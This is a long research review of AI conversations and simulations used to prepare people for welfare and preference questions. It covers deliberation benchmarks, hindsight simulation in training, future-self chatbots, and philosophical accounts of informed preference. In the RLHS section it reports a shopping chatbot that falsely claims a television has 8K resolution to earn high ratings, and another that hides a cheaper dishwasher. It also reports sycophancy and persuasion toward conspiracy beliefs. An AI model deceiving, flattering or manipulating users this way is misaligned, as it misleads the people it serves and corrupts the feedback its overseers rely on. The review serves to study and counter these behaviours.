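Transcripts suggest that people became more moderate because they considered other perspectives more, not because their arguments improved. The effect was concentrated among people who had been unsure at the start, who tended to follow political leaders, and who had little contact with the other party. They may have had the most to learn, but may also have been the easiest to influence. When people were retested after a month, the effects had only partly lasted.

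Moderation is not a good aim for a welfare question, though it can be a reasonable one in politics, where opponents have to live with a shared decision. Someone who rates a condition with extreme pain below 0 may have understood it perfectly well, and an AI that moved her toward the middle of the scale would make her answer worse.

### DeliberationBench

If an AI changes people's answers, researchers need a way to judge whether the change is an improvement. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose comparing it with how people's answers change in deliberative polls. People who disagree about a policy may still accept such a poll's balanced procedure as fair.

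The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. They had 4,088 people rate some of these proposals from 0 to 10, talk to one of six language models, and rate the proposals again. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the participants discussed the topic of their proposals, for ten minutes on average, and the rest discussed travel.

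For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the AI conversations with the average change in the poll. The two were positively correlated, both for the political proposals and for those about chatbots. There was no such correlation among people who had talked about travel, so the correlation came from discussing the topic and not simply from using a chatbot. The six models had very similar effects, although people's ratings of the conversations differed quite a bit between models.

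However, an AI's effects can correlate perfectly with those of polls and still differ from them. Suppose polls changed support for three proposals by +1, 0 and −1 points, and an AI changed it by +0.8, +0.3 and −0.2. The correlation is perfect because every AI change equals 0.3 plus half the change in the poll. Yet the AI raised support for the proposal that deliberation left unchanged, and reduced support much less for the one that deliberation made less popular. Researchers also have to compare the sizes of the changes to detect a constant push like this.

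The polls narrowed the spread of opinion, reducing its standard deviation by 0.13 points, but it rose by about 0.1 points after the AI conversations. This rise was statistically significant, but it did not differ significantly from the change among people who had discussed travel. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank in the polls and stayed about the same after the AI conversations.

This trial and the others show no consistent effect of AI conversations on strong opinions. Socratic dialogue moderated them, while DeepMind's AI left them about as strong as the video did. The three systems had different instructions and discussed different subjects, and the instructions probably matter a good deal, so we can't assume that a result from one reflection agent holds for another.

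### Finding a standard for welfare questions

The same approach would need a trusted set of answers to welfare questions, and each obvious candidate has a problem. Patients' values are available for many conditions, but using them to judge an AI would repeat the circular reasoning in studies of previews.

Another possibility is to compare the AI's effects with those of other methods of preparing people. But recordings of patients raised the public's values, while some group discussions lowered them and others left the averages almost unchanged, so an AI could not match them all. An AI that matched the recordings would also copy any bias in the choice of speakers.

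Researchers can still use the accuracy test for beliefs. They could ask people what they expect before and after a conversation with an AI, then compare both sets of answers with diaries from a random sample of patients. If the expectations become more accurate, the AI has informed people, whether their values then rise or fall.

No such test exists for how much a person should care about a loss, so researchers can only test whether the AI itself is influencing the answers. They could give three groups the same facts and have one reflect with an AI, one with a human interviewer and one with a form. If the groups end up with the same beliefs but different values, the way of reflecting has affected the answers. Comparing several AIs would reveal less, because they may share the same leanings. That could be why the six models in the study by Hewitt and colleagues had similar effects.

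### Persuasion and flattery

Language models can be much more persuasive when instructed to be. Hewitt and colleagues note that their models, without such instructions, changed opinions only modestly compared with models in earlier research that were meant to persuade. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which conversations with an AI durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. They also cite a 2026 paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. If an AI can persuade people of both true and false claims, a lasting change of mind is not evidence that someone is better informed.

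This matters for surveys because the organisation that runs the AI may benefit from a particular answer. A drug company, for example, would gain if people thought the disease its drug treats was worse. It might achieve this without making false claims if its AI asked a few more questions about what patients lose than about what they keep.

Flattery is a different problem, because it pushes each person towards the view she already holds. Nepal and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which flattering replies made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. They add that developers may encourage flattery by training models on human ratings of replies. Raters may reward replies that simply feel supportive.

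In the career trial, the share of the agent's messages that contained praise ranged from 24% to 73% across participants, and this made no detectable difference to how they fared. That doesn't contradict the laboratory results, because the audit counted praise and reassurance but didn't measure whether the agent had endorsed a bad plan. Everyone also received some praise, so the trial didn't test the effect of having none.

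In a welfare survey, an AI could do more harm by agreeing with people than by praising them. If a woman writes that her life would be over without her sight, a sympathetic reply that this makes sense may make her more confident in a guess she has barely thought about. The average might not reveal the problem, because people who start with low values and people who start with high ones would move in opposite directions. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that flattery may explain why participants' opinions spread out after talking with an AI, but they did not test this.

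People may also adopt the AI's way of describing their feelings. Nepal and colleagues mention a study in which people who wrote a diary with a language model adopted its emotional framing. In the career trial, by contrast, only two of participants' 6,491 messages shared more than a fifth of their wording with what the agent had just written. This check would not detect participants restating the agent's ideas in their own words.

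### Rules that a transcript can check

An instruction such as "be neutral" is hard to enforce because nothing in a conversation shows that the AI has broken it. Nepal and colleagues recommend rules that someone can check against the transcript. The first three rules below are theirs, and the rest follow from problems that arose in other studies in this field.

| Rule | How to check it |
|---|---|
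| Ask for a decision once, and accept "I don't know" as an answer | Count repeated requests after a reply without a decision |
| Don't praise an option while asking the person to choose | Look for praise in every message that asks for an answer |
| Raise one counterpoint in each session | Log the counterpoint and report how many people received one |
| Ask equally about what a person would lose and what would remain | Count both kinds of question |
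| Ask why the person is focusing on one subject before changing it | Look for that question before each change of subject |
| State only facts from a published list | Compare each factual claim with the list |
| Put only the person's own points in the summary, and let her correct it | Trace each point back to one of her messages |

The researchers told the students' version of the career agent to ask one question at a time, but about 40% of its messages contained several. They also required at least 15 student replies per session, but only 7% of sessions had that many. Even rules this easy to check need enforcement as well as clear wording. Software could check each message before the person sees it, and a second model could be used only to write the counterpoint.

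Before counting challenges, losses or requests to decide, a survey team would also need worked examples of each. The two human coders in the audit agreed least about what counted as a challenge, partly because it was hard to tell whether a doubt came from the agent or the participant.

Even a perfect transcript shows what the AI wrote but not how it affected the person. To measure that effect, researchers could randomly vary one feature, such as whether the AI's counterpoint describes how people adapt to sight loss or what they never get back. If the two groups of respondents then hold the same beliefs but value blindness differently, the AI's choice of counterpoint partly determines their answers.

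## Outcomes and future selves simulated by an AI

The AIs in the last section mostly asked questions, and people had to imagine the answers. An AI can also describe how a choice might turn out. In hindsight simulation, raters see a simulated outcome of an AI's advice before they rate the advice. Other researchers have built chatbots that play a person's older self, who has supposedly lived with a choice for decades.

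### Showing the outcome before the rating

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on people's ratings of its replies. Raters usually judge advice right after reading it, and the advice itself influences their guess about how well it will work.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopper who asks a chatbot for the cheapest television with 8K resolution, which gives a very sharp picture. Televisions A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) both have it. Television B costs $1,010, and its listing gives no resolution. The chatbot can see these details, but the shopper can't. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that B had 8K resolution, and the shopper chose B. If she rates the service at that point, she thinks she has found a bargain, so the false claim earns a high score. Any disappointment with the television would come too late to affect that rating.

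Hindsight simulation changes the order of events:

1. The chatbot advises the user.
2. Another model simulates the user's decision, such as buying B.
3. A world model, which predicts what follows from an action, simulates the outcome, such as a television without 8K resolution.
4. The rater sees the conversation, the decision and the outcome, and only then judges the advice, usually by comparing it with another chatbot's.
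5. Training makes the preferred kind of advice more likely, and the process repeats.

A chatbot trained this way told the same shopper, correctly, that C was the cheapest television with 8K resolution.

### Why the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the rater

Liang and colleagues distinguish two estimates of how much good the advice will do. An immediate rating depends on what the rater believes after reading the advice, while a hindsight rating depends on what the world model predicts. A chatbot can raise an immediate rating by giving better advice or by making the rater too optimistic, but the optimism shouldn't raise a hindsight rating, provided that the world model isn't given the conversation when it predicts what each action leads to. For example, a false claim about B may persuade the shopper to buy B, but the simulated television still won't have 8K resolution.

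This is why Liang and colleagues say that the method works even if the outcomes come from the AI's own world model. The world model may make mistakes, but its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot has no incentive to exploit the user's trust.

Their theorem is about something narrower, namely how far ahead the rater has to see. It assumes that the benefit in each period lies between a lowest value L and a highest value H, and that each later period counts less by a factor γ. It also assumes that the rater is more likely to pick the better of two outcomes the more they differ. If she sees N periods ahead, the difference she sees between two outcomes is off by at most

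γ^(N+1) × (H − L)/(1 − γ)

compared with seeing the whole future. With γ = 0.9 and H − L = 1, the largest possible error is 9 if N is 0, about 1.1 if N is 20, and about 0.05 if N is 50.

The formula accounts for simulated outcomes that stop too early, but not for ones that are wrong. The claim about the AI's own world model therefore relies on the separate argument about incentives. That argument shows that the chatbot has no incentive to mislead, but not that its advice will be good. Suppose that moving a parent into a care home would improve a family's life by 2 points on some scale, and that help at home would improve it by 5. If the world model overstates the benefit of care homes by 6 points, raters will see an improvement of 8 for the care home and 5 for help at home. The chatbot will then learn to recommend care homes, even if it never lies about them. An error that added 6 points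 to both options would not affect the comparison.

The incentive argument could also fail if developers use the model they are training to write the outcomes. If cheerful outcomes get higher ratings, training might make the model's simulations more cheerful. Using a fixed copy of the model as the simulator would prevent this.

### Three kinds of advice and one study with people

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each setting, a customer with a requirement could choose one of three options or buy nothing. Each option had a price and eight features, some of which were missing from the chatbot's information. Buying nothing scored 0, and a purchase that failed the requirement scored −1. If a purchase met the requirement, its score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. The television shopper would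 therefore score 1 for C and 1,438/1,860, or 0.77, for A.

A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and the rater, so no human rated anything during training. In the main experiments, it also simulated the outcomes. The researchers trained smaller Llama models on 10,000 comparisons in each setting. The results below are for one of these models in the shopping setting, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

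| How the chatbot was trained | Customer satisfaction | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, with outcomes from the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, with outcomes from the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot's own model simulated outcomes less accurately than the large model, but training on its simulations still raised the benefit above zero. The pattern was the same for restaurants and courses. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered the actual benefit, while training on hindsight ratings raised the benefit.

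The researchers then had 200 people try two shopping chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and one on hindsight. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked about features or prices, and read replies the chatbot had generated in advance. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

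| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who had only the first ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good. That is strong evidence against relying on immediate ratings when the user can't check the advice. It is weaker evidence for simulation, because the outcomes people saw were facts from the product list, which a simulator would sometimes get wrong.

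Liang and colleagues also checked whether the large model was a fair substitute for human raters. For ten shopping scenarios, 30 people each chose the better of two chatbots, and the majority agreed with the model every time. With so few scenarios, this could plausibly happen even if the true rate of agreement were only about 75%. Taking the majority also hides disagreement between people, which matters little for a required product feature but a lot for questions about how to live.

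### From a missing feature to how a life would feel

The product list shows whether a television has 8K resolution and, because the researchers told each person what to want, whether buying it was a good choice. When a chatbot advises someone to move her mother into a care home, no list shows how the move will turn out, and families want different things.

In the formula V = 1 − w·b, a preview should help the rater estimate the loss b and leave the weight w to her. A simulator might write, "Six months later, your mother has settled in and you feel relieved." This states how everyone feels, so it supplies the whole product w·b and leaves the rater little to judge. The simulator could instead describe events, such as that the mother has joined the choir, has fallen once and phones her daughter twice a day, and let the rater decide how much each matters.

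The simulator still has to choose which events to include. It could stop after the first bad month or continue until the mother has made friends. It could follow the daughter, who now sleeps through the night, or the mother, who doesn't. Like a film or a recording, the story could mislead even if everything in it is likely.

A chatbot can benefit when an outcome leaves out information, as in one failure that Liang and colleagues report. A shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Model A cost $950 and model B cost $770, and both had them. A chatbot trained on hindsight told her that only A did, so she bought A. Its racks were adjustable, and nothing in the outcome revealed that she could have saved $180. The researchers attribute this failure to showing raters only the item that the customer bought. They also tested a fuller version of hindsight that reveals everything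 about the options. For a life decision, a simulator would have to invent the outcome of the option that the person rejected.

Good advice can also turn out badly. If help at home works well for eight families in ten, a rater who sees one simulated family has a 20% chance of seeing a failure, and may then rate good advice too low. Averaging the ratings over many simulated families solves this problem, but only if the simulator gets the proportion of failures right.

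DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) describes ReQueST, an earlier method with a more deliberate way of choosing which hypothetical events to show. It teaches an AI agent about dangers before the agent encounters them. A model of the environment generates hypothetical behaviour, a user scores it step by step, and a second model is trained to predict the scores. The system searches for behaviour whose predicted score is most uncertain, behaviour predicted to score very well or very badly, and behaviour unlike any earlier examples. If the user gives a low score to behaviour that was predicted to score very well, this reveals a mistake in the system's model of what the user wants.

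In a simple navigation task, agents trained this way never entered a trap, although they had learned about it only from hypothetical examples. Advice about care homes could similarly include the best and worst likely outcomes and those whose ratings are hardest to predict. But DeepMind tested the method only with simulated users, on that task and a car-racing game. It also found a trade-off between realistic and informative examples, so a rater might learn most about her own priorities from a future that is very unlikely to happen.

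### Conversations with an older self

A future-self chatbot shows an outcome to the person who has to make the choice, rather than to a rater as in hindsight simulation, and lets her ask questions. In *Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024), young adults described their lives so far and what they hoped to have achieved by age 60. They then uploaded a photograph, and software added wrinkles and white hair. The language model GPT-3.5 wrote memories for the older self, and each participant exchanged messages with that self for 10 to 30 minutes.

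The instructions largely determined how the simulated life turned out. The older self had to be successful in whatever career the person had named, tell the happiest stories about its family, and mention that the future might differ from what the person expected. In the researchers' example, someone who hopes to teach biology meets a retired teacher who remembers helping a struggling student pass the class.

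The study had 344 participants. On a seven-point scale, anxiety fell by 0.68 among those who talked to the older self, by 0.12 among those who talked to an ordinary chatbot, and by 0.04 among those who only answered the questions about their lives. It rose by 0.21 among those who did none of these things. The difference between the older self and the ordinary chatbot was not quite statistically significant.

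People who talked to the older self also felt more connected to their future selves, by 0.42 points, compared with 0.22 for those who only answered the questions. The conversation had no significant effect on optimism or on how much people considered the consequences of their actions. A pleasant story can reduce anxiety whether or not it is likely to come true, so feeling calmer doesn't necessarily mean that people learned anything about their future.

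Later versions looked and sounded more real. In *Future You*, Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared text, voice and talking-avatar versions of a simulated future self with a neutral chatbot in a study of 92 people. All three versions strengthened people's connection to their future selves. The versions did not differ significantly from one another, but a study of this size could have missed a modest difference. People who found the conversation more persuasive tended to gain more (a correlation of 0.39).

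Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Letters from Future Self*, asked 36 young South Koreans to write to themselves three years in the future. A third wrote the reply themselves, a third received a reply written by an AI, and a third chatted with the AI. A week later, participants were still clearer about their career goals than before, with no significant difference between the groups. With 12 people in each group, only a large difference would have been detectable.

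The interviews suggest that people may be more likely to doubt a reply they write themselves. One person who wrote their own knew little about the job and worried that the letter was "a rosy fantasy". Another, who received the AI's letter, remembered thinking, "This could really be what I look like in three years." A third asked the AI how long it would take to pass an exam, and it answered that two years should be enough, given the person's effort and dedication. These are only a few remarks, but the second and third people seem to have treated the AI as a source of knowledge about a future it had made up.

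### Meeting several possible selves

In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 to name a decision they were facing and unsure about, such as choosing between law school and medical school, and to say which option they favoured. Most then spent seven to ten minutes talking to one or more animated avatars of their future selves, 30 years older, which spoke in a copy of their voice. A control group thought about the decision as they usually would.

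| Future selves that people met | Change of preference | Future-self group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One who had chosen option A | Switched to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| One who had chosen option B | Switched to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Both | Switched to either A or B | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| Both, and one who had chosen an option suggested by the AI | Chose the AI's option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

The paper's abstract describes the effect of meeting a single future self as significant, but the p-values in the results section are 0.068 and 0.054, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The first also looks too low, because the percentages for option A correspond to seven of 38 people and three of 37, and a one-sided exact test on those numbers gives about 0.17. There is stronger evidence that people switched more after meeting both future selves, or chose the AI's suggestion.

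It is harder to tell what the avatars contributed. The AI based its extra option on each person's goals, so someone choosing between medicine and engineering might meet a professor of bioengineering. The control group never heard of such an option, so the 20% may have responded to a good idea that one line of text could have conveyed. A fairer control group would read the suggestion without meeting an avatar.

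Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend showing people a future self for each option, because meeting only one can push them towards that option. This is a good rule, and it resembles the test of giving people equal previews. But the researchers instructed the AI to describe the best realistic version of every path, so people who met two future selves heard two success stories. These may help someone rank law and medicine but not judge how good either life would be.

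The study also recorded what people intended to do but not whether they later did it. Those who changed their minds had weaker intentions to follow through. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't look for harms such as unrealistic expectations.

### Checking the portrait against a life

Most of these older selves describe lives about 30 years away, so nobody can yet know whether the descriptions are accurate. For now, researchers can only measure how realistic, persuasive or trustworthy the conversation seemed. High scores are not reassuring, because an inaccurate description does more damage when people believe it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues include among the possible misuses a false picture of the future that harmfully influences present behaviour.

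A shorter horizon makes it possible to check the AI's letters against what happened. Jeon and colleagues ran their experiment in 2024 and the letters describe 2027, so the researchers could ask participants that year whether they had passed the exam, and whether they worked in the job the letter described or had given it up.

Researchers could also test simulated future selves against long-running surveys, some of which have followed people since the 1990s and recorded what they hoped for at 20. They could give an AI only those early answers, ask it to portray each person at 50, and compare the portrait with the later records. The AI would have an advantage that it lacks when predicting the next 30 years, because it has already learned about the recessions and inventions of the period. If its portraits were no closer to the truth than the average life of people who had given similar answers,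 the personal details would be making the portraits more convincing without making them more accurate.

Such records can show whether someone became a teacher, and perhaps what she said about her satisfaction, but not what her life would have been like as an engineer. A simulated older self who chose engineering describes that unlived life, so the nearest evidence available to researchers would be engineers who once resembled her. Those engineers can also describe their own lives, but choosing which ones to ask raises the same problems as choosing which patients to ask.

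### Making simulated outcomes safer to use

Several simulators would be better than one, but adding more doesn't remove a bias they all share. Models that learned from the same text may well share a bias toward happy endings, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. Disagreement is more useful because it shows raters which parts of a story are uncertain. Liang and colleagues tried two world models separately but didn't combine them.

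Each option should come with a bad outcome as well as a good one. But if one in ten moves into a care home goes badly, a rater who sees one success and one failure may think the odds are even. She could instead see ten short outcomes, one of them bad, or the pair with the odds stated beside it. She should also see outcomes for help at home, so that a chatbot can't benefit from hiding the better option, as the chatbot that sold the dishwasher did.

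Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest telling people, "This is one possible future, not a prediction." That is honest, but it doesn't tell them how likely that future is. A simulator could give a probability for each event that someone can check, such as a 70% chance that the mother still lives in the home after a year. Researchers could then check whether about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happened. For feelings, reporting what a random sample of real families said would be better than inventing a probability of being happy.

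The same researchers would let people correct a future self that seems false to them. This makes sense for facts about the present, such as when the AI has left out a brother. Corrections to the simulated future need more care, because a person who deletes every disappointment will end up with the story she wanted to hear.

Comparing simulated outcomes with real ones is the most important safeguard, because the others can all fail without anyone noticing. A developer could store the simulated outcomes when a chatbot gives advice, then ask a random sample of users six months later what they did and what happened. If families reported more falls or fewer visits than the simulator had predicted, the developer could correct the simulator before using it to train another chatbot. The sample would have to include people who ignored the advice, and the developer would need to follow up with people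 who didn't reply, because families who are struggling may have less time for a survey.

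## Changes that alter the judge and changes no one has lived

A developer can ask families six months later how a care home worked out. Their answers are a good check if they still care about the same things as when they chose, but some choices change what people care about. A woman who has a child will judge parenthood as a parent, with values she may not have held before. There are also changes that no one has experienced. If a treatment could make people far happier than anyone has ever been, researchers would have to ask whether that would be good for people before anyone had tried it.

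### Judges who have lived both lives

John Stuart Mill proposed in *Utilitarianism* that we settle which of two pleasures is better by asking people who have experienced both. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes how this test inspired informed-preference accounts of well-being. On these accounts, something is good for a person if she would want it once she fully understood what it was like.

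Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows why the accounts became so demanding. If whatever a person wants is good for her, a harmful drug is good for anyone who wants it and doesn't know its effects. Philosophers therefore required that the person have information about the option. But someone choosing between two films also needs to know how each would affect her, so they also required experience of every option, the intelligence to understand it all and freedom from errors of reasoning.

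By then the informed self may have little in common with the actual one. Shemmer gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and longs to work on difficult theorems. That longing is poor evidence of what would make the labourer's own life go well.

Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed two of the best-known versions. In Brandt's, a person goes through what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which she pictures every relevant fact repeatedly and vividly, and whatever she still wants afterwards is rational to want (Velleman, 1988, *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*). Railton instead makes the informed self an adviser. A person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if fully informed about himself and his situation. The labourer's informed self, for example, may love theorems and still want something else for the labourer.

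The philosopher David Enoch asks why information should matter if wanting something is what makes it good. People change the battery in a watch because the right time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, they would have no reason to change the battery.

Sobel replies that information corrects a person's picture of what she wants. A woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they would be unhappy together, wants a marriage that she can't have. Similarly, an ice-cream taster cleans her palate between flavours so that she can taste each one properly, not because she has already decided which she should prefer. This reply also supports giving people previews, since an answer about blindness is of little use if the person is imagining something else.

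### What full information would take

Velleman objects that the same facts can affect a person differently depending on how she pictures them, as with the film and the diary about macular degeneration. Going over every version repeatedly doesn't show which of the resulting desires to trust. Nobody can know everything, so the account also depends on an imagined change to her mind that makes room for the facts, and different changes could produce different preferences.

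In an earlier paper, *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel asked how the informed self would learn what each possible life is like. She could read reports, but reports can't convey what some experiences are like. She could live the lives one after another, but the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. In Sobel's example, someone who has lived through many possible first kisses can't experience the next one the way someone who has never kissed anyone would.

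Three lives can be put in six orders, and ten lives in more than 3.6 million. If order matters, as it did for the contact-lens volunteers, the informed self's preference depends on which order she happens to follow.

Sobel also considered erasing a person's memory of each life before she lives the next. Every first kiss would then be new to her, but she would need all the memories back to compare the lives. Shemmer summarises the difficulty as having to occupy conflicting points of view at once. If she has lived as a devout nun and as a convinced atheist, she has to remember both lives from some standpoint, and neither the nun's nor the atheist's is neutral. Her informed self at 20 might also disagree with her informed self at 60.

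Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, raises more practical difficulties. Learning enough about every possible life could take many lifetimes, and going over the same facts repeatedly could leave a person bored or bitter. That person's reaction would then partly reflect how she was informed.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that the informed self, whom she calls the Ideal Advisor, can speak for the actual person. In a review, Norlin (1995) gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how uncomfortable this makes them. But if the woman has no empathy herself, she may not care what an empathetic advisor wants, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie merely because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to.

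Rosati also argues that such an advisor may be impossible. Suppose the choice is between a life of close attention to other people and a life of not noticing them. To appreciate either life fully, someone must already be a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change so completely that she might have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

### Asking for less than full information

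Many replies lower the standard for what the informed self must know. Murphy (1999) thinks a more modest requirement might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. Norlin suggests defining full information as everything the person herself is capable of knowing. This definition makes the informed self possible, but it ties a person's good to her powers of imagination. If she can't imagine enjoying music, the account may leave out how good a musical life would be for her.

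Another reply is that people can compare some lives even if they can't compare all of them. *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's summary of Sobel's argument with comments from readers, includes the example of a day spent reading a good book and a day spent being beaten up by angry baboons, which anyone can rank without full information. Another commenter suggests that if equally well-informed versions of a person recommend different lives, those lives may be incomparable.

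Gwern also describes a reply by Stephen Campbell, who would have the informed self compare the lives two at a time by how satisfying they are. A life gets two points for a win and one for a tie. Suppose she can't tell whether X or Y is more satisfying, or whether Y or Z is, but finds X clearly more satisfying than Z. X then gets three points, Y two and Z one, so the method gives a ranking even though two lives that each tie with a third don't always tie with each other.

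Asking only about satisfaction avoids much of the problem of deciding whose values to use, but it leaves out anything that matters apart from how a life feels. Someone might learn that the most satisfying life she could have would be that of a serial killer who enjoyed his crimes, and still not want that life.

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers Rosati by including a person's ideals among her motives. The woman who criticises her friends may lack empathy but wish to be kinder. Her advisor's empathy would then help her with something she already cares about. Her wish matters because the standard for judging a person's life should not be completely alien to her own goals, which is how *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* explains the appeal of desire-based accounts.

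Shemmer imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, and who then wants the actual person to convert too. He thinks such advice must be justifiable, at least in principle, to the actual person or to someone she has good reason to trust. Researchers could apply this condition in a survey by asking a woman, after a preview, for a reason for her new answer that her earlier self would have accepted. "I didn't know that reading a label takes five minutes" would pass, but "I now see that sight is everything" might not. The second reason could reflect a change in her values even if it feels to her like a discovery.

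None of these replies shows that an ideally informed judge exists for every choice. Yet Sobel, one of the main critics of informed-desire accounts, wrote in 2009 that they were still the most plausible available. A preview can correct a specific false impression even if it gives people far less than full information.

### Experiences that change the person who chooses

A transformative experience teaches a person something she could not have known beforehand and may change what she cares about. The philosopher L. A. Paul set out the problem this creates in a 2014 book, and Villiger's *Transformative Experience* (2024) reviews the debate that followed. Paul distinguishes two effects, and *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination* quotes her definitions. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches something that only that kind of experience can teach, and personally transformative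 if it changes someone deeply, for example by changing her core preferences. Tasting an unfamiliar fruit may have only the first effect, but having a child often has both.

People usually make a personal choice by imagining each outcome, valuing it and picking the best. Paul argues that someone who can't imagine an outcome can't value it, and so can't compare it with the others. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) calls this gap "a hole where we'd normally plug in the value". Even if the person could fill the gap, the experience might change her preferences, and she would have to decide whether to use her present or later ones.

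In Paul's best-known example, a person has the chance to become a vampire. All her friends who have done it say they love it, but they are vampires now, so their approval may reflect their new tastes. In *Transformative Choice*, Paul discusses parenthood and notes that people ordinarily combine testimony with their own sense of how they would respond. A woman deciding whether to have a child can hear from hundreds of parents, but on Paul's view she lacks that sense of how she herself would respond.

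One reply is that knowing what something is like comes in degrees. *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* argues that some versions of Paul's argument may use the phrase in two senses. A childless woman may be unable to know exactly what parenthood is like, but she may not need exact knowledge to estimate its value. She can listen to parents, watch how they behave and draw on similar experiences. *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination* adds that Paul's strict definition leads her to overlook the more useful question of how people can train themselves to imagine their own futures.

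A partial preview may be enough to make a choice if it narrows the range of possible values. Suppose a woman looks after her baby niece for a week and concludes that her life as a parent would be between 5 and 9 out of 10. If she expects her life without a child to be a 3, she can choose without knowing more. If she expects it to be a 7, the preview hasn't settled the question, and an honest answer would give the range rather than an invented number.

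She can learn about broken nights and cancelled evenings from the week, but not how attached she would become to her own child. Like other trials, the week also leaves out the effect of knowing that the change is permanent. Researchers can treat it as evidence about some parts of parenthood and ask about the missing parts separately.

A strong enough preview may also change the person judging. A man who spends a month in a monastery to find out what faith is like may come out a believer. He now knows more about religious life, but he may also have lost the standards by which he meant to assess it. Before he enters, he might reasonably worry that the month will change his judgment and that he will mistake some of that change for better understanding. If he recorded his reasons beforehand, he could at least compare them with his later ones.

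Paul suggests that people facing a transformative choice can ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. That may be a good way to decide, but it doesn't answer a question about welfare, because a person can want the discovery and still have no idea how well her life will go.

### Expecting to be glad afterwards

The woman can expect to be glad if she has a child, because parents usually say that they are glad they had theirs. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009) that even a correct prediction of this kind can fail to justify the choice.

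One of her examples is a teenager deciding whether to have a baby now or wait. If she has the baby, she will love him and be glad that he exists, and her love will make that gladness reasonable. But it doesn't follow that having a baby as a teenager was the better choice. If she waits and has a different child at 28, she will love that child and be glad that she waited.

Harman also considers parents deciding whether to treat their baby's deafness. If they don't, he may grow up happy, with deafness an important part of his life, and everyone may later be glad they decided as they did. Their being glad wouldn't show that refusing the treatment was right, since they might have been just as glad if he had been treated.

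When people expect to be glad of a choice, their expectation is better evidence for that choice if their reason for being glad already exists. Someone who dreads swimming lessons may expect to be glad of them because they will let her swim in the sea, which she already wants to do. The teenager expects to be glad because of an attachment that the choice itself will create. Asking people to predict their reaction to each option would help distinguish these cases. If they expect to be glad whichever option they choose, that expectation isn't evidence for one option over another.

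Harman's argument allows a welfare question to count the mother's love for her child, since that love makes her life better while she lives it, however the love began. But "Are you glad you had your child?" is a different question. A mother may be exhausted, lonely and short of money, and still be unable to wish her child away. Researchers who measure her well-being by her gladness would overestimate it, so they should ask how her days go and how good her life is for her.

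A person's preferences can also change so that she prefers whichever option she didn't choose. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and prefer being married if she doesn't. She would regret either choice, whereas the teenager would endorse either one, so neither person's later preference provides a stable standard.

### Weighing past, present and future values

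In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group who have to make a joint decision. Each self assigns a value to each option, and the person chooses by taking a weighted average of those values, so that no one self decides alone.

In this invented example, a woman scores two lives from 0 to 10, one with a child and one without. The future self in each column is the woman as she would be if she lived that life.

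| Self | Weight | Having a child | Not having a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 0.1 | 3 | 7 |
| Present | 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| Future | 0.4 | 9 | 7 |
| Weighted average | | 6.4 | 6.5 |

For having a child, the average is 0.1 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.4, slightly below the 6.5 for not having one. If she moves 0.1 of the weight from her present self to her future self, having a child scores higher, at 6.8 compared with 6.6. The calculation shows the disagreement, but the answer depends on the weights she chooses, and no preview can determine those.

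Pettigrew allows people some freedom in setting the weights, and gives a reason to count future selves less if they have little in common with the present one. Suppose a drug would make the woman adore a life that her past and present selves would both score 1, so that her future self would score it 10. With a weight of 0.8 on the future self and 0.1 on each of the others, the drugged life would have a weighted total of 8.2, higher than both options in the table. With the table's weights, its total would be only 4.6.

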